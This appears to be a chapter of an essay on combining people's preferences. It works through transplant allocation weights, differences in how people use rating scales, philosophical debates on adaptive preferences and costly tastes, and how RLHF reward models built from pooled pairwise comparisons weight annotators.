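Zilberstein and colleagues trained a policy for the average weights on donor and patient records from January to March 2019, then simulated it on the rest of that year. They compared it with the current US rules, with a "greedy" policy that always picks the patient predicted to gain the most life years, and with the best allocation a planner could have made knowing every future donor and patient.

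| | Current policy | Greedy | Optimised | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Waiting-list survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
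| Score | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best score | 0.66 | 0.92 | **0.95** | 1.00 |

The optimised policy beats the current one on everything except distance, so it would score higher under most reasonable ways of averaging the 26 people's priorities. About nine tenths of its advantage comes from life years. The simulator estimates those with statistical models, and the policy uses similar estimates to choose recipients, so part of the advantage may come from errors in the estimates.

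The current policy sorts patients into tiers by urgency, blood type and distance, and then by time on the list. *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team, describes the policy's main purpose as reducing deaths among the sickest people waiting. The 0.66 therefore measures how well the policy serves the 26 respondents' priorities, which it was not designed to serve.

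### Setting everyone's weights to the same length

As with Ana's penalty rates for the caution setting, a person's answers reveal only the ratios between their six weights. Before averaging several people's weights, somebody has to decide how large each person's set of weights should be overall.

Zilberstein and colleagues scale each person's six weights so that their squares add up to 1, then take the mean across people and report it as shares that add up to 1. They acknowledge that averaging requires some common normalisation, and that they could instead have made each person's weights add up to 1 from the start. The two rules give the same shares for a single person but can give different shares for a group.

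Suppose Ana cares only about life years, while Ben cares equally about all six outcomes:

| Rule | Ana's weight on life years | Each of Ben's six weights | Life years' share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights sum to 1 | 1 | 0.167 | **0.58** |
| Euclidean length is 1 | 1 | 0.408 | **0.41** |
| Largest weight is 1 | 1 | 1 | **0.29** |

In the second row, the average weight on life years is (1 + 0.408)/2 = 0.704, and the average on each other outcome is 0.204. The six averages add up to 1.725, so life years get 41% of the total. Ben's weights are 2.45 times as large as in the first row, while Ana's are the same. The Euclidean rule therefore gives more influence to people who care about many things.

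Suppose a reform would improve life years by a tenth of its scale and worsen each of the other outcomes by a tenth of theirs. The reform raises average utility only if life years have more than half the total weight. It passes if weights sum to one and fails under the other two rules, even though neither Ana nor Ben has changed any answers.

The Euclidean rule can sensibly be interpreted as giving everyone equal influence. Each person pulls the average toward their own priorities equally hard, and nobody can pull harder by claiming to care more. That may be the right principle for a consultation, much as we give people one vote each, but it doesn't account for how much each person has at stake. If Ben is waiting for a heart and Ana is a healthy academic, he probably has far more to lose from a bad policy, and we couldn't tell this from their answers. If we judged his stake to be ten times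 hers and multiplied his weights by ten, the share for life years would fall from 0.41 to 0.20.

Zilberstein and colleagues describe their average as maximising "utilitarian social welfare over the elicited stakeholder utilities". This is correct once every person's weight vector has length one. They also prove that if each person's weights are accurate to within a certain error, the average is too, but they take the lengths of the vectors as given.

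### The ends of the scales

Converting outcomes to a scale from 0 to 1 affects what the weights mean. A weight of 0.37 for life years is the value of going from 5 years per heart to 22, though no policy in the simulation got beyond 10.21. A weight of 0.28 for waiting-list survival is the value of going from 50% to 100%. Dividing each weight by the width of its scale shows that one more life year per heart is worth about 3.9 percentage points of waiting-list survival.

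If the life-years scale had run from 5 to 15, someone with exactly the average weights would have made the same trade-offs, but their weight on life years would have been 0.26, below the 0.33 on waiting-list survival. So the finding that people put life years first depends partly on the scale going up to 22.

Such a change alters only the labels for one person, but for a group it also alters how much each person counts, because the length of an arrow depends on the units. Suppose we halve the width of the life-years scale. Ben's weight on life years halves relative to his other weights, since the full scale now covers half as many years. Ana's only weight stays at 1. Under the Euclidean rule, the average weighted the original range of life years 3.4 times as heavily as the range of any other outcome before the change, and it weights that same number of years 5.6 times as heavily afterwards.

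The 0.66 and the 0.95 are ratios, so they also depend on where zero is set. The published scores fit the average weights if distance is entered as a negative number, with 731 miles counted as −0.731. On the 0-to-1 scale used in the questions, every policy's score would be 0.04 higher, and the current policy would reach 0.69 of the best score instead of 0.66. The share of the possible improvement over the current policy doesn't depend on where zero is set. The optimised policy achieves 84% of that improvement and the greedy policy 77%. These gains are still large, but they leave more room for improvement than 0.95 suggests.

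On a straight scale, raising waiting-list survival from 50% to 60% is also worth as much as raising it from 90% to 100%. Some people would consider the first increase more urgent.

### Who was asked

The respondents disagreed a good deal. For hard-to-match patients, the standard deviation of the weights (0.16) is larger than their mean (0.10). Since weights can't be negative, a few people must have given these patients much more weight than the rest did. For example, 24 people with a weight of 0.054 and two with 0.65 would produce both figures. In that case, nobody's weight would be near the mean, and the two high weights would make the mean nearly twice the median.

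Averaging gives a minority with strong preferences some influence, which may be desirable, but it also rewards exaggeration, as it did with Chloe's reported target. If each person's weights sum to one, a single respondent out of 26 can raise the average weight on hard-to-match patients from 0.10 to more than 0.13 by switching from the average weights to putting all their weight on those patients. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, warn that people may try to manipulate the choice of attributes as well as their weights. Zilberstein and colleagues mention that designers could replace the mean with a rule that is fairer or harder to manipulate.

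The makeup of the sample is a larger problem. The researchers recruited through academic communities. Fourteen of the 26 respondents had doctorates, 15 lived in the Northeast and one in the South, and two lived outside the United States. The published demographics list nobody as Black and don't record whether anyone was a patient, a donor's relative or a transplant surgeon, although the position paper names all of these as stakeholders. The study compares its number of responses to the number of large US transplant centres, but the respondents did not represent those centres.

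Another 22 people quit after an average of 8.3 questions, and the researchers excluded them. Equal length gives the same influence to everyone who finishes and none to anyone who doesn't. A long questionnaire may well exclude people who are ill or busy, who could have the most at stake.

The official consultation on heart allocation was much larger. *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (Messick, 2024) reports 702 responses, including 396 from transplant hospital professionals and 138 from patients or caregivers. After adjustment for the mix of respondents, medical urgency received 37.4% of the weight, priority for children 23.7%, and good outcomes after a transplant only about 6%.

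The 26 academics put life years first, but the wording of the questions may explain more of this apparently sharp disagreement than the choice of people does. Respondents in the official exercise judged which characteristics should move a patient up the list, and "good post-transplant outcomes" is not the same as life years gained. All five groups of respondents also ranked the factors in the same order, and each gave urgency between 36.5% and 37.9%. Asking patients and surgeons the outcome questions would help settle this.

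### How the US weights lung patients

The United States already allocates lungs with a weighted score. A committee of experts chose the weights at the end of a process that Miller and Alcorn (2021) describe in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*. Researchers first inferred the weights implicit in the old rules. Then 196 people compared attributes in pairs, analysts simulated ten possible sets of weights, and a team at MIT calculated how much each goal would gain from more weight. The MIT team found, for instance, that raising the priority for children above 30% would achieve nothing further.

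| Attribute | Implicit in old rules | Survey | Adopted in 2021 | After the 2025 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Being under 18 | 4% | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Being hard to match | 5% | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Having donated an organ | – | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Distance and efficiency | 81% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

A weight depends on the ends of its scale, and the 81% is an extreme case. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, explains that the figure comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over more realistic distances, the weight was far lower, though still the largest.

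The survey figures also depend on how much weight each group gets. Transplant hospital professionals made up 44% of the respondents, so a plain average leans towards their views. The table instead weights six groups equally, which cuts the professionals' share to a sixth. When respondents weighed urgency against survival after transplant, the professionals gave urgency 56% and the general public gave it 36%. Staff of the organisations that recover organs ranked past donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last.

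Like the heart study, the lung policy needs a scale for each attribute, but the committee debated the shapes of the scales in ethical terms. The scale for survival after transplant is a straight line, because each extra day counts the same. The scale for urgency is a curve that rises steeply for the sickest patients. Miller and Alcorn explain that when someone who can wait four days loses one of them, they lose a quarter of their remaining chance of an offer, while someone who can wait 100 days loses only 1%.

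The resulting score makes comparisons between patients explicit. If the scale for survival runs from zero to five years, each expected year is worth 5 points. Being under 18 is worth 20 points, the same as four expected years, and having donated an organ is worth the same as one year. A parent or a surgeon can look at these figures and object. The choice to measure the 26 arrows by Euclidean length is harder to object to, even though it also determines whose priorities prevail.

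Weights that are chosen openly can still be disputed and changed. In November 2025 the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, raised the weight on efficiency in lung allocation from 10% to 15% and reduced the other weights proportionally. In its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, attributes the change to hospitals increasingly receiving lungs out of the official order. The meeting summary from OPTN (2025) acknowledges that the short timetable had limited the modelling and that out-of-order cases were already falling. According to the Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes*, the lung committee unanimously opposed the change because it feared more deaths among the most urgent patients. HRSA has announced that the new weights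 are now in effect.

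## Whether two people who report the same dissatisfaction feel the same

The heart study gave its 26 respondents equal influence, although some may have had much more at stake than others. A designer could try to find out who did by asking people to rate their dissatisfaction on a slider from 0 to 100. But two people, Ana and Ben, may use the slider differently even if neither exaggerates on purpose. Ana's 70 may describe the same feeling as Ben's 80, and a ten-point change may mean more for her than for him, so adding their ratings could be misleading.

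### Rating the darkness of a circle

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured differences in how people use rating scales with calibration questions, which ought to have the same answer for everyone. Respondents saw circles in three shades of grey and rated how dark each one was, on a slider from "lowest level possible" to "highest level possible". They also rated how curvy some lines were and how large a region was on an invented continent. In nine more questions, they read descriptions of situations, such as having a good or bad memory, and rated them as if they were their own. Of the 5,970 people in the US who completed the survey in 2022, 3,358 passed the quality checks.

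Each person's ratings were roughly a straight-line function of everyone else's, so two numbers can describe how someone uses the scale. A shifter moves all of a person's answers up or down. A stretcher spreads them out or squeezes them together around a centre, which the team estimated at about 60. If an average respondent would rate something *w*, a given person's rating is about

60 + shifter + stretcher × (w − 60)

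The standard deviation of the shifters was 7.9 points, and 95% of the stretchers were between 0.4 and 1.6. Suppose Ana uses the scale like an average respondent, while Ben is about one standard deviation above average on both numbers and Chloe one below. If all three suffer the same fall in satisfaction, they report it like this:

| Person | Shifter | Stretcher | Rating before | Rating after | Reported loss |
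|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1.0 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Ben | +8 | 1.3 | 68 | 42 | 26 |
| Chloe | −8 | 0.7 | 52 | 38 | 14 |

A system that adds up reported losses would count Ben's nearly twice as heavily as Chloe's, so stretching the scale acts as a hidden weight. Shifting the scale doesn't change a sum of losses, but it does affect a system that helps the worst-off first, which would pick Chloe both before and after the fall.

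These habits last. When 2,472 of the respondents answered the calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later, about 89% of the variation in stretchers and 55% of the variation in shifters persisted. Age, income, religion and other characteristics explained only 14% of the variation in stretchers and 7% in shifters, so someone's background doesn't predict these habits well.

Correcting one person's answers is harder than correcting a group's. Even with 18 calibration questions, the typical standard error of a stretcher was 0.27, so if Ben's estimate is 1.3, his actual stretcher could plausibly be 0.8 or 1.8. Benjamin and colleagues therefore adjust averages and other statistics for whole samples. That may be good enough for a city that wants to know how satisfied its residents are, but not for an assistant that three colleagues share. A system that serves the same people for years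 could keep asking them calibration questions, though they might get tired of answering them.

The adjustment hardly changed how life satisfaction varied with income, marriage and other characteristics, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. Most groups used the slider in much the same way near 70, the average rating for life satisfaction, but not near 55, the average for freedom from anxiety. The adjustment also cut the variance of all four main well-being measures by more than half, so people's well-being was much less unequal than the raw ratings suggested. About four fifths of that reduction came from removing random error and only one fifth from correcting scale use.

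As a check, the team asked people to rate their height on the slider and also to give it in feet and inches. If the slider ratings tracked measured height perfectly, the standardised relationship between the two would be 1. It was 0.49 before the adjustment and 0.85 after it. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. Part of the improvement must come from removing random error, but the results suggest that the method works in the right direction. Only about three fifths of the differences in scale use carried over from one kind of question to another, so the method misses some of the problem when it uses Ben's ratings of grey circles to adjust his ratings of happiness.

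The straight-line relationship also describes only how one person's ratings translate into another's, so it doesn't show that a step from 20 to 30 is the same change in feeling as a step from 80 to 90. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) found only mild departures from equal steps in its experiments. It then recalculated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers on well-being, allowing for departures of that size. This rarely changed whether something raised or lowered well-being, but the relative sizes of the effects were unreliable, and a system needs those to trade Ana's loss against Ben's gain.

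### Anchoring vignettes

In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and three colleagues proposed a method that stays closer to the subject of the survey. People rate their own situation and then, on the same scale, the situation of someone in a short description, called an anchoring vignette. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate their housing at 55. They then read about a tenant whose heating fails for a week every winter. Ana rates that tenant's housing at 40 and Ben rates it at 70. Ana has rated her own housing above the tenant's and Ben has rated his below it, so their equal ratings probably describe unequal housing. In surveys that King and colleagues analysed, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did, but adjusting for the vignettes reversed the order.

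The method assumes that people apply the same standard to themselves as to the person in the vignette, and that everyone imagines the same situation. Benjamin and colleagues report that the economist Angus Deaton doubted that people do. Someone who has always been warm may be unable to imagine what winter is like for the tenant, and readers may fill in missing details from their own lives. In Benjamin and colleagues' survey, the correlation between people's average well-being rating and their average vignette rating was 0.39, compared with 0.12 for the visual questions. The higher correlation may mean that vignettes are a better guide to how people rate their lives, or that people project their own lives onto the vignettes. If they do project, an adjustment based on vignettes would remove some of the real differences between people along with the differences in scale use.

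### Ratings and later decisions

Ratings can still be useful. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used annual surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia over periods of 20 to 34 years. It tested whether satisfaction with a home, partner, job or health predicted moving house, separating, changing jobs or going into hospital the following year. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted these events better than a set of facts about income, employment, education and family.

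The margins were often small. For separations in Australia, the model with the satisfaction score explained 19.3% of the variation, compared with 19.1% for the model with the other facts. For job changes in the UK, the figures were 4.4% and 2.0%. The exceptions were moving house in Australia and hospital stays in Australia and the UK.

These comparisons adjust for each person's own average, so they show that Ana becomes more likely to leave her job when her score for it falls, but not that her 4 out of 10 means the same as Ben's. Kaiser and Oswald also plotted the scores without that adjustment, and people with lower scores were again more likely to leave. So scores are partly comparable between people. But even when the pattern across thousands of people is smooth, two people who give the same score may differ greatly in how dissatisfied they feel.

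### How 1,500 people rated AI answers

Developers of language models usually ask people which of two answers is better. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked for ratings instead because they wanted to know how strongly people preferred one answer to another. Their 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers asked for some conversations about values or controversial subjects. Each participant saw up to four models' answers to their opening message and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see.

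Most participants used more than half of the scale for these opening answers, but the scores clustered at the ends of the slider (1 and 100) and its starting position (50). Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that some people, especially those with less education, similarly use only a few focal numbers in life satisfaction surveys. Ignoring this habit had made the benefits of education and income look too small. If the same is true of people who rate AI answers, raw scores may misrepresent some groups more than others.

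Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are less comparable between people than rankings are. They plotted the raw scores beside a standardised version, which gives each score as the number of standard deviations above or below that participant's own average. But as Benjamin and colleagues point out, standardising people's answers also removes real differences between them. A PRISM participant with a low average may be a harsh rater or have picked topics that the models handled badly.

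The team ranked the models by how often one model's answer beat another's, with a 5-point threshold for ties, and otherwise ignored the size of the gaps. Applying the same threshold to everyone still involves a comparison between people. Someone with a stretcher of 0.4 would report a 10-point difference as 4 points, and the method would treat it as a tie.

The study measured welfare by a model's average rating and by how often people would choose its answers over the others shown. An average rating assumes that a point from one person is worth as much as a point from another, whether the scores are raw or standardised. The choice measure gives everyone one vote, however much they care. In the US sample, the best model on this measure had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when shown with three others.

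Calibration questions would be difficult to write for data like these. If every participant rated the same few answers, people who disagree about abortion would rate an answer on abortion differently, and the adjustment would treat their disagreement as a difference in how they use the slider. Questions about grey circles avoid this problem, but they are a less direct guide to how people rate answers.

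### People who disagree with themselves

A person's rating may not even match their own earlier one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should check whether annotators' answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They searched PRISM for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same participant. In 136 of the 683 pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant rated the same stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

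The text was identical in 44 of the inconsistent pairs. The researchers judged that the participant had no real preference in 25 of these cases, had formed an opinion on the spot in 14, had made a mistake in 4 and had a genuine but unsettled view in 1. These cases are few and were selected for being inconsistent, so they don't show how common each problem is among ratings in general. Some ratings may also have changed because participants rated opening answers side by side, and a plain greeting may look better next to three poor replies than next to three good ones.

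The team also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests would be. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording. The same person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

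Random inconsistency would matter less than differences in how people use the scale, because only the inconsistency tends to average out over many answers from one person. But in PluriHarms the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others. Leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Such a filter may improve the data, but it also gives more influence to people who see more harm. Consistent raters may also be answering different questions. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and someone who always takes it to mean "comforting" would both pass every test of consistency.

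Simpler questions avoid some of these difficulties. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable. Three people judged each prompt, and for 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted more than one answer. Asking only for the best answer would have hidden this. But adding up these judgements still assumes that everyone has a similar standard for what is acceptable.

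### Contentment in bad conditions

With perfect calibration, equal ratings would always mean equal feelings. Benjamin and colleagues warn that even a common scale would not be enough to compare welfare, partly because the question may not capture what the researcher means by welfare. Sen's worry about people who come to terms with deprivation is an example.

Sen's evidence came partly from health surveys. In a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent. Only about one in forty widows did, although widows were generally more deprived. Sen later pointed out that people in the Indian state of Kerala, where life expectancy was high, reported far more illness than people in Bihar, where it was much lower.

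Some of the gap between widows and widowers in reported illness could come from differences in how they used the scale. If the widows felt just as unwell as the widowers but reserved the word "ill" for something worse, vignettes describing particular symptoms could reveal this. But if the widows had come to be less bothered by their symptoms, their answers accurately reported how they felt, and calibration would not change those answers.

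The philosopher Jon Elster examined this process in the 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should determine what is just if people have adjusted those wants to fit what they can get. Some changes in wants are not suspect, such as when people deliberately learn to want less or discover from experience what they like. Elster suggested that reversibility helps to distinguish these changes from the suspect kind. A person who prefers the country while living there, the city after moving, and the country again after moving back is probably adapting to whatever is available. If they still prefer the city after moving back, they have probably learned something from living there.

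The main danger in discounting people's reports of contentment is that the reports may be accurate. In a 1999 study by Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger, just over half of the participants with serious and lasting disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. Outsiders often assume that such lives go badly, and many disabled writers regard that assumption as prejudice. A designer who adjusted these ratings downwards would overrule the people who know most about those lives.

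Changing what people are offered may be better than rewriting their answers. A housing system could inspect every flat and offer a repair to a tenant who had stopped asking for them. The system would learn more from her response than from her earlier silence, and she could still refuse.

### Costly tastes

People can also report a lot of dissatisfaction when they have plenty. Suppose a housing system divides 12 hours of a decorator's time between Ana and Ben. Ana would be happy with 4 hours. Ben has taught himself to love hand-finished plaster and wants all 12. Each feels one unit of dissatisfaction for every hour they fall short and reports it honestly.

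| Rule | Ana's hours | Ben's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the largest dissatisfaction | 2 | 10 |
| Minimise the total, with Ben's rate slightly higher | 0 | 12 |
| Minimise the total, with Ana's rate slightly higher | 4 | 8 |
| Divide the hours equally | 6 | 6 |

If the rates are equal, the total is 4 for any split that gives Ana between 0 and 4 hours. Minimising the largest dissatisfaction gives Ben more hours because he has developed a taste that takes more hours to satisfy. Adding up may also do this, depending on how much an hour benefits each of them.

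In 1981, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin used costly tastes to argue against making people's welfare equal. He thought people should have fair shares of resources and satisfy their tastes from their own share. Ana and Ben would get 6 hours each, and Ana could sell Ben the 2 hours she doesn't want. Dworkin made an exception for disabilities and for cravings that people wish they didn't have.

G. A. Cohen replied in 1989 that people often can't help having costly tastes. In one of his examples, Paul loves photography and Fred loves fishing, but only Fred can afford his hobby. If Paul never chose to love photography and can't enjoy anything cheaper, he seems to be worse off partly because of bad luck. Cohen therefore thought the important distinction was between choice and bad luck, rather than between tastes and resources. A system that collects only ratings can't make either distinction. For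 example, Ben would report the same dissatisfaction with rough plaster if the dust set off his asthma.

### Needs and resources instead of feelings

T. M. Scanlon argued in 1975 that the strength of a person's claim on others depends on how urgent the interest is, not on how strongly they feel about it. A man might be willing to go without decent food to build a monument to his god. Others may have a duty to help him eat, but that doesn't give them an equally strong duty to help with the monument. Rawls likewise compared people by their shares of "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities, income and the social conditions for self-respect, which are useful whatever someone wants from life. Under either approach, the widow in poor health would get help even though she doesn't complain, and Ben wouldn't get extra hours for his plaster.

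US lung allocation already works roughly like this. Its score includes how long a patient can expect to survive without a transplant, but not how badly the patient wants one. A housing system could similarly put a broken boiler ahead of chipped paint, regardless of which tenant complains more.

Sen objected that equal resources can do unequal amounts of good. Someone who uses a wheelchair may need more money than other people to get around as easily. Arrow made a similar point against Rawls in 1973 with the example of a haemophiliac who needs expensive treatment to be as safe from bleeding as anyone else. If health is added to Rawls's list of goods, the list needs weights, just as an index of quality of life does. Sen proposed looking instead at what people are able to do and be, but these abilities and states need weights too.

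Scanlon accepted that a ranking of urgency might be partly a convention, but it could still be the best standard available to people with different tastes who have to justify their claims to one another. People can argue about it in public, as surgeons and patients did about the lung scores, whereas nobody can inspect how Ben's reported dissatisfaction relates to what he feels.

Measures of need work best when basic needs are at stake. A designer can use them to rank a broken boiler above chipped paint, but they help little with the assistant's caution setting, because Ana doesn't need fewer interruptions in the way she needs heating. For that setting, the designer still has to rely on what Ana, Ben and Chloe report or choose.

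## Language models trained on pooled comparisons

When people pick the better of two answers instead of rating each one on a slider, they never have to decide whether an answer deserves 70 or 80, so differences in how they use a scale can't distort the data. Many language model developers collect choices like these for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. However, the training still requires a number for each answer, and the formula that turns choices into numbers introduces its own unit.

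### From A-or-B choices to a reward

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with an exchange from the PRISM dataset. A participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the participant preferred that answer. For training, the developer keeps the question, the two answers and which one the participant preferred.

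The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each answer a number *r*. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

| Reward of A minus reward of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

Fitting means looking for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If there were only one pair of answers and 73 of 100 people chose A, the best fit would give A a reward about 1 higher than B's. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

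The standard fit treats all the comparisons as if one person had made them. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this person a "mythical user". If A is chosen 73 times out of 100, the fitted reward is the same whether everyone leans mildly towards A or 73 people love it and 27 hate it.

In the last step, the developer trains the language model to maximise

expected reward − τ · KL

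KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started. This penalty discourages strange answers that exploit errors in the reward model. If the optimisation works perfectly, it multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/τ) and then rescales the results to sum to 1. With τ at 0.1, a reward advantage of only 0.2 multiplies an answer's probability relative to its rival's by 7.4.

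### Choice noise as a unit of welfare

The Bradley–Terry model can be interpreted as describing how a person chooses between two answers. The person has a utility for each answer, random noise is added to both utilities, and the person picks the answer with the higher total. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes this for a group whose members have different utilities but the same scale of noise.

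That common scale determines how much one person's preferences count relative to another's. Suppose the difference between two answers matters equally to Ana and Ben, but Ben's choices are twice as noisy. Ana might pick her favourite 88% of the time and Ben 73%. The model would then assign Ana a utility gap of 2 and Ben a gap of 1. It would assign the same gaps if their choices were equally noisy and Ana cared twice as much. The model therefore treats people who answer more consistently as if they cared more.

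There is a philosophical case for such a unit. The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881 that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice should count the same for everybody. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, supported this in 1975 with an argument that is easiest to follow with two people, Ana and Ben. Ng assumed that a change is an improvement if one of them prefers it and the other can't tell the difference. If a change raises Ana's welfare by one noticeable step and lowers Ben's by slightly less than one, Ben doesn't notice, so the change is an improvement. Ten such changes raise Ana's welfare by ten steps and lower Ben's by just under ten, and a series of improvements should itself be an improvement. The argument works equally well with Ana and Ben swapped, so one of her steps must be worth the same as one of his.

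Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa reached a similar conclusion in 2019 from a different condition. Roughly, when only one person's situation changes, the planner should notice the change if and only if that person does. The planner must then add up utilities, weighting each person's utility in inverse proportion to the smallest difference they notice.

Psychologists often define a just-noticeable difference as one that people detect 75% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 75% chance corresponds to a utility gap of 1.1, whoever is choosing. Counting units of noise is therefore equivalent to counting noticeable steps. If Ng's argument is right and we accept the ethical premise about changes that nobody notices, choices can supply an exchange rate between people's utilities after all.

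I would not rest much on that premise when the choices are between chatbot answers, because consistency can have so many other causes.

Edgeworth and Ng were concerned with differences in how people feel, whereas a comparison of two answers measures how reliably someone tells them apart. If Ben slightly prefers British spelling and picks it every time, the formula can fit his choices only with an infinite gap between the two spellings, even though he barely cares.

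Skill causes a similar problem. Suppose two answers recommend different doses of a drug, and one dose is dangerous. A pharmacist spots the error and picks the safe answer 95% of the time. Chloe, who is going to take the drug, picks it 55% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the gap between the two answers is 2.9 for the pharmacist and 0.2 for Chloe, so the pharmacist, who has nothing at stake, counts almost fifteen times as much as Chloe.

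Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the effect of limited attention. The log-odds of a choice (the logarithm of the chance of picking one answer divided by the chance of picking the other) are

η + β · Δ

Here Δ is how much better one answer would seem after careful thought, β is how much attention the comparison gets, and η covers habits such as favouring the first answer or a familiar format. An even split can mean that two answers are about equally good, or that they differ a lot in a way that is hard to see. Log-odds of 0.2 could come from a difference of 0.2 with full attention (β = 1) or a difference of 4 with very little (β = 0.05). Collecting more choices of the same kind can't show which explanation is right.

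Uneven attention can put the fitted rewards in the wrong order even when most people choose the better answer in every pair. In an example from Xing, people who thought carefully would value answers A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0. They see the difference between B and C easily but struggle with the other pairs, so the log-odds of their choices are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C. Most people still choose A over B or C, but the best-fitting rewards are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first.

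Xing also looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous models' answers. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was circular, meaning no single set of rewards could reproduce it. Chance alone would produce about 2.5%. Uneven attention may not explain the excess, since combining people with different tastes can also produce circular variation.

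### Why the pooled reward doesn't maximise the sum

Suppose we accept choice noise as the unit anyway. A pooled reward can still favour the answer with the lower total utility. Let Ana prefer answer A by 4 units, while Ben, Chloe and their colleague Dan each prefer answer B by 1:

| Person | Utility of A minus utility of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +4 | 0.982 |
| Ben | −1 | 0.269 |
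| Chloe | −1 | 0.269 |
| Dan | −1 | 0.269 |
| All four | **Sum: +1** | **Average: 0.447** |

The sum favours A, but people chose B more often in the pooled data, so the reward model scores B 0.21 higher. With τ at 0.05, a language model that initially gave the two answers equally often would end up giving B almost 99% of the time.

The curve that converts utility gaps into probabilities flattens as the gaps grow. Ana's first unit of preference raises her chance of choosing A by 23 percentage points, but her fourth raises it by only 3. She moves the average about twice as far as Ben does, although her gap is four times his. Even if she preferred A by a million units, the average would rise only to 0.452 and B would still win. More noise in people's choices could make A win. If everyone's gaps were a tenth as large relative to the noise, the curve would be nearly straight over that range and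 the average would be 0.506.

Aouad and colleagues show that the same thing happens across many different comparisons. Under certain assumptions about the data, the pooled fit recovers a weighted average of users' utilities, and each user's weight depends on how unpredictable their choices are. For a single comparison, this unpredictability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of choosing A. It is 0.25 for someone who is equally likely to choose either option and 0.018 for Ana. So the choice of unit gives a consistent person large utilities, but the pooled fit then gives those utilities less weight.

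*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the pooled fit ranks three or more answers by a version of the Borda count if the developer has unlimited data and the reward model can give every answer any score. In this version, an answer's score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the developer happened to include.

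Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, the rest prefer B to A, and everyone chooses consistently. With only these two answers, A wins. Now add a paraphrase of B that everyone finds slightly worse than B. A still gets 55% against each version, but B gets 45% against A and 100% against its paraphrase, for an average of 72.5%. B now wins because its average is higher, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates. To use it, the developer has to choose a measure of how similar two answers are.

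A real reward model can also go wrong when people agree, because it uses the same parameters to score every answer and so can't score each one independently. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple kind of reward model, trained with any of a broad family of losses, can rank an answer below another that every annotator likes less.
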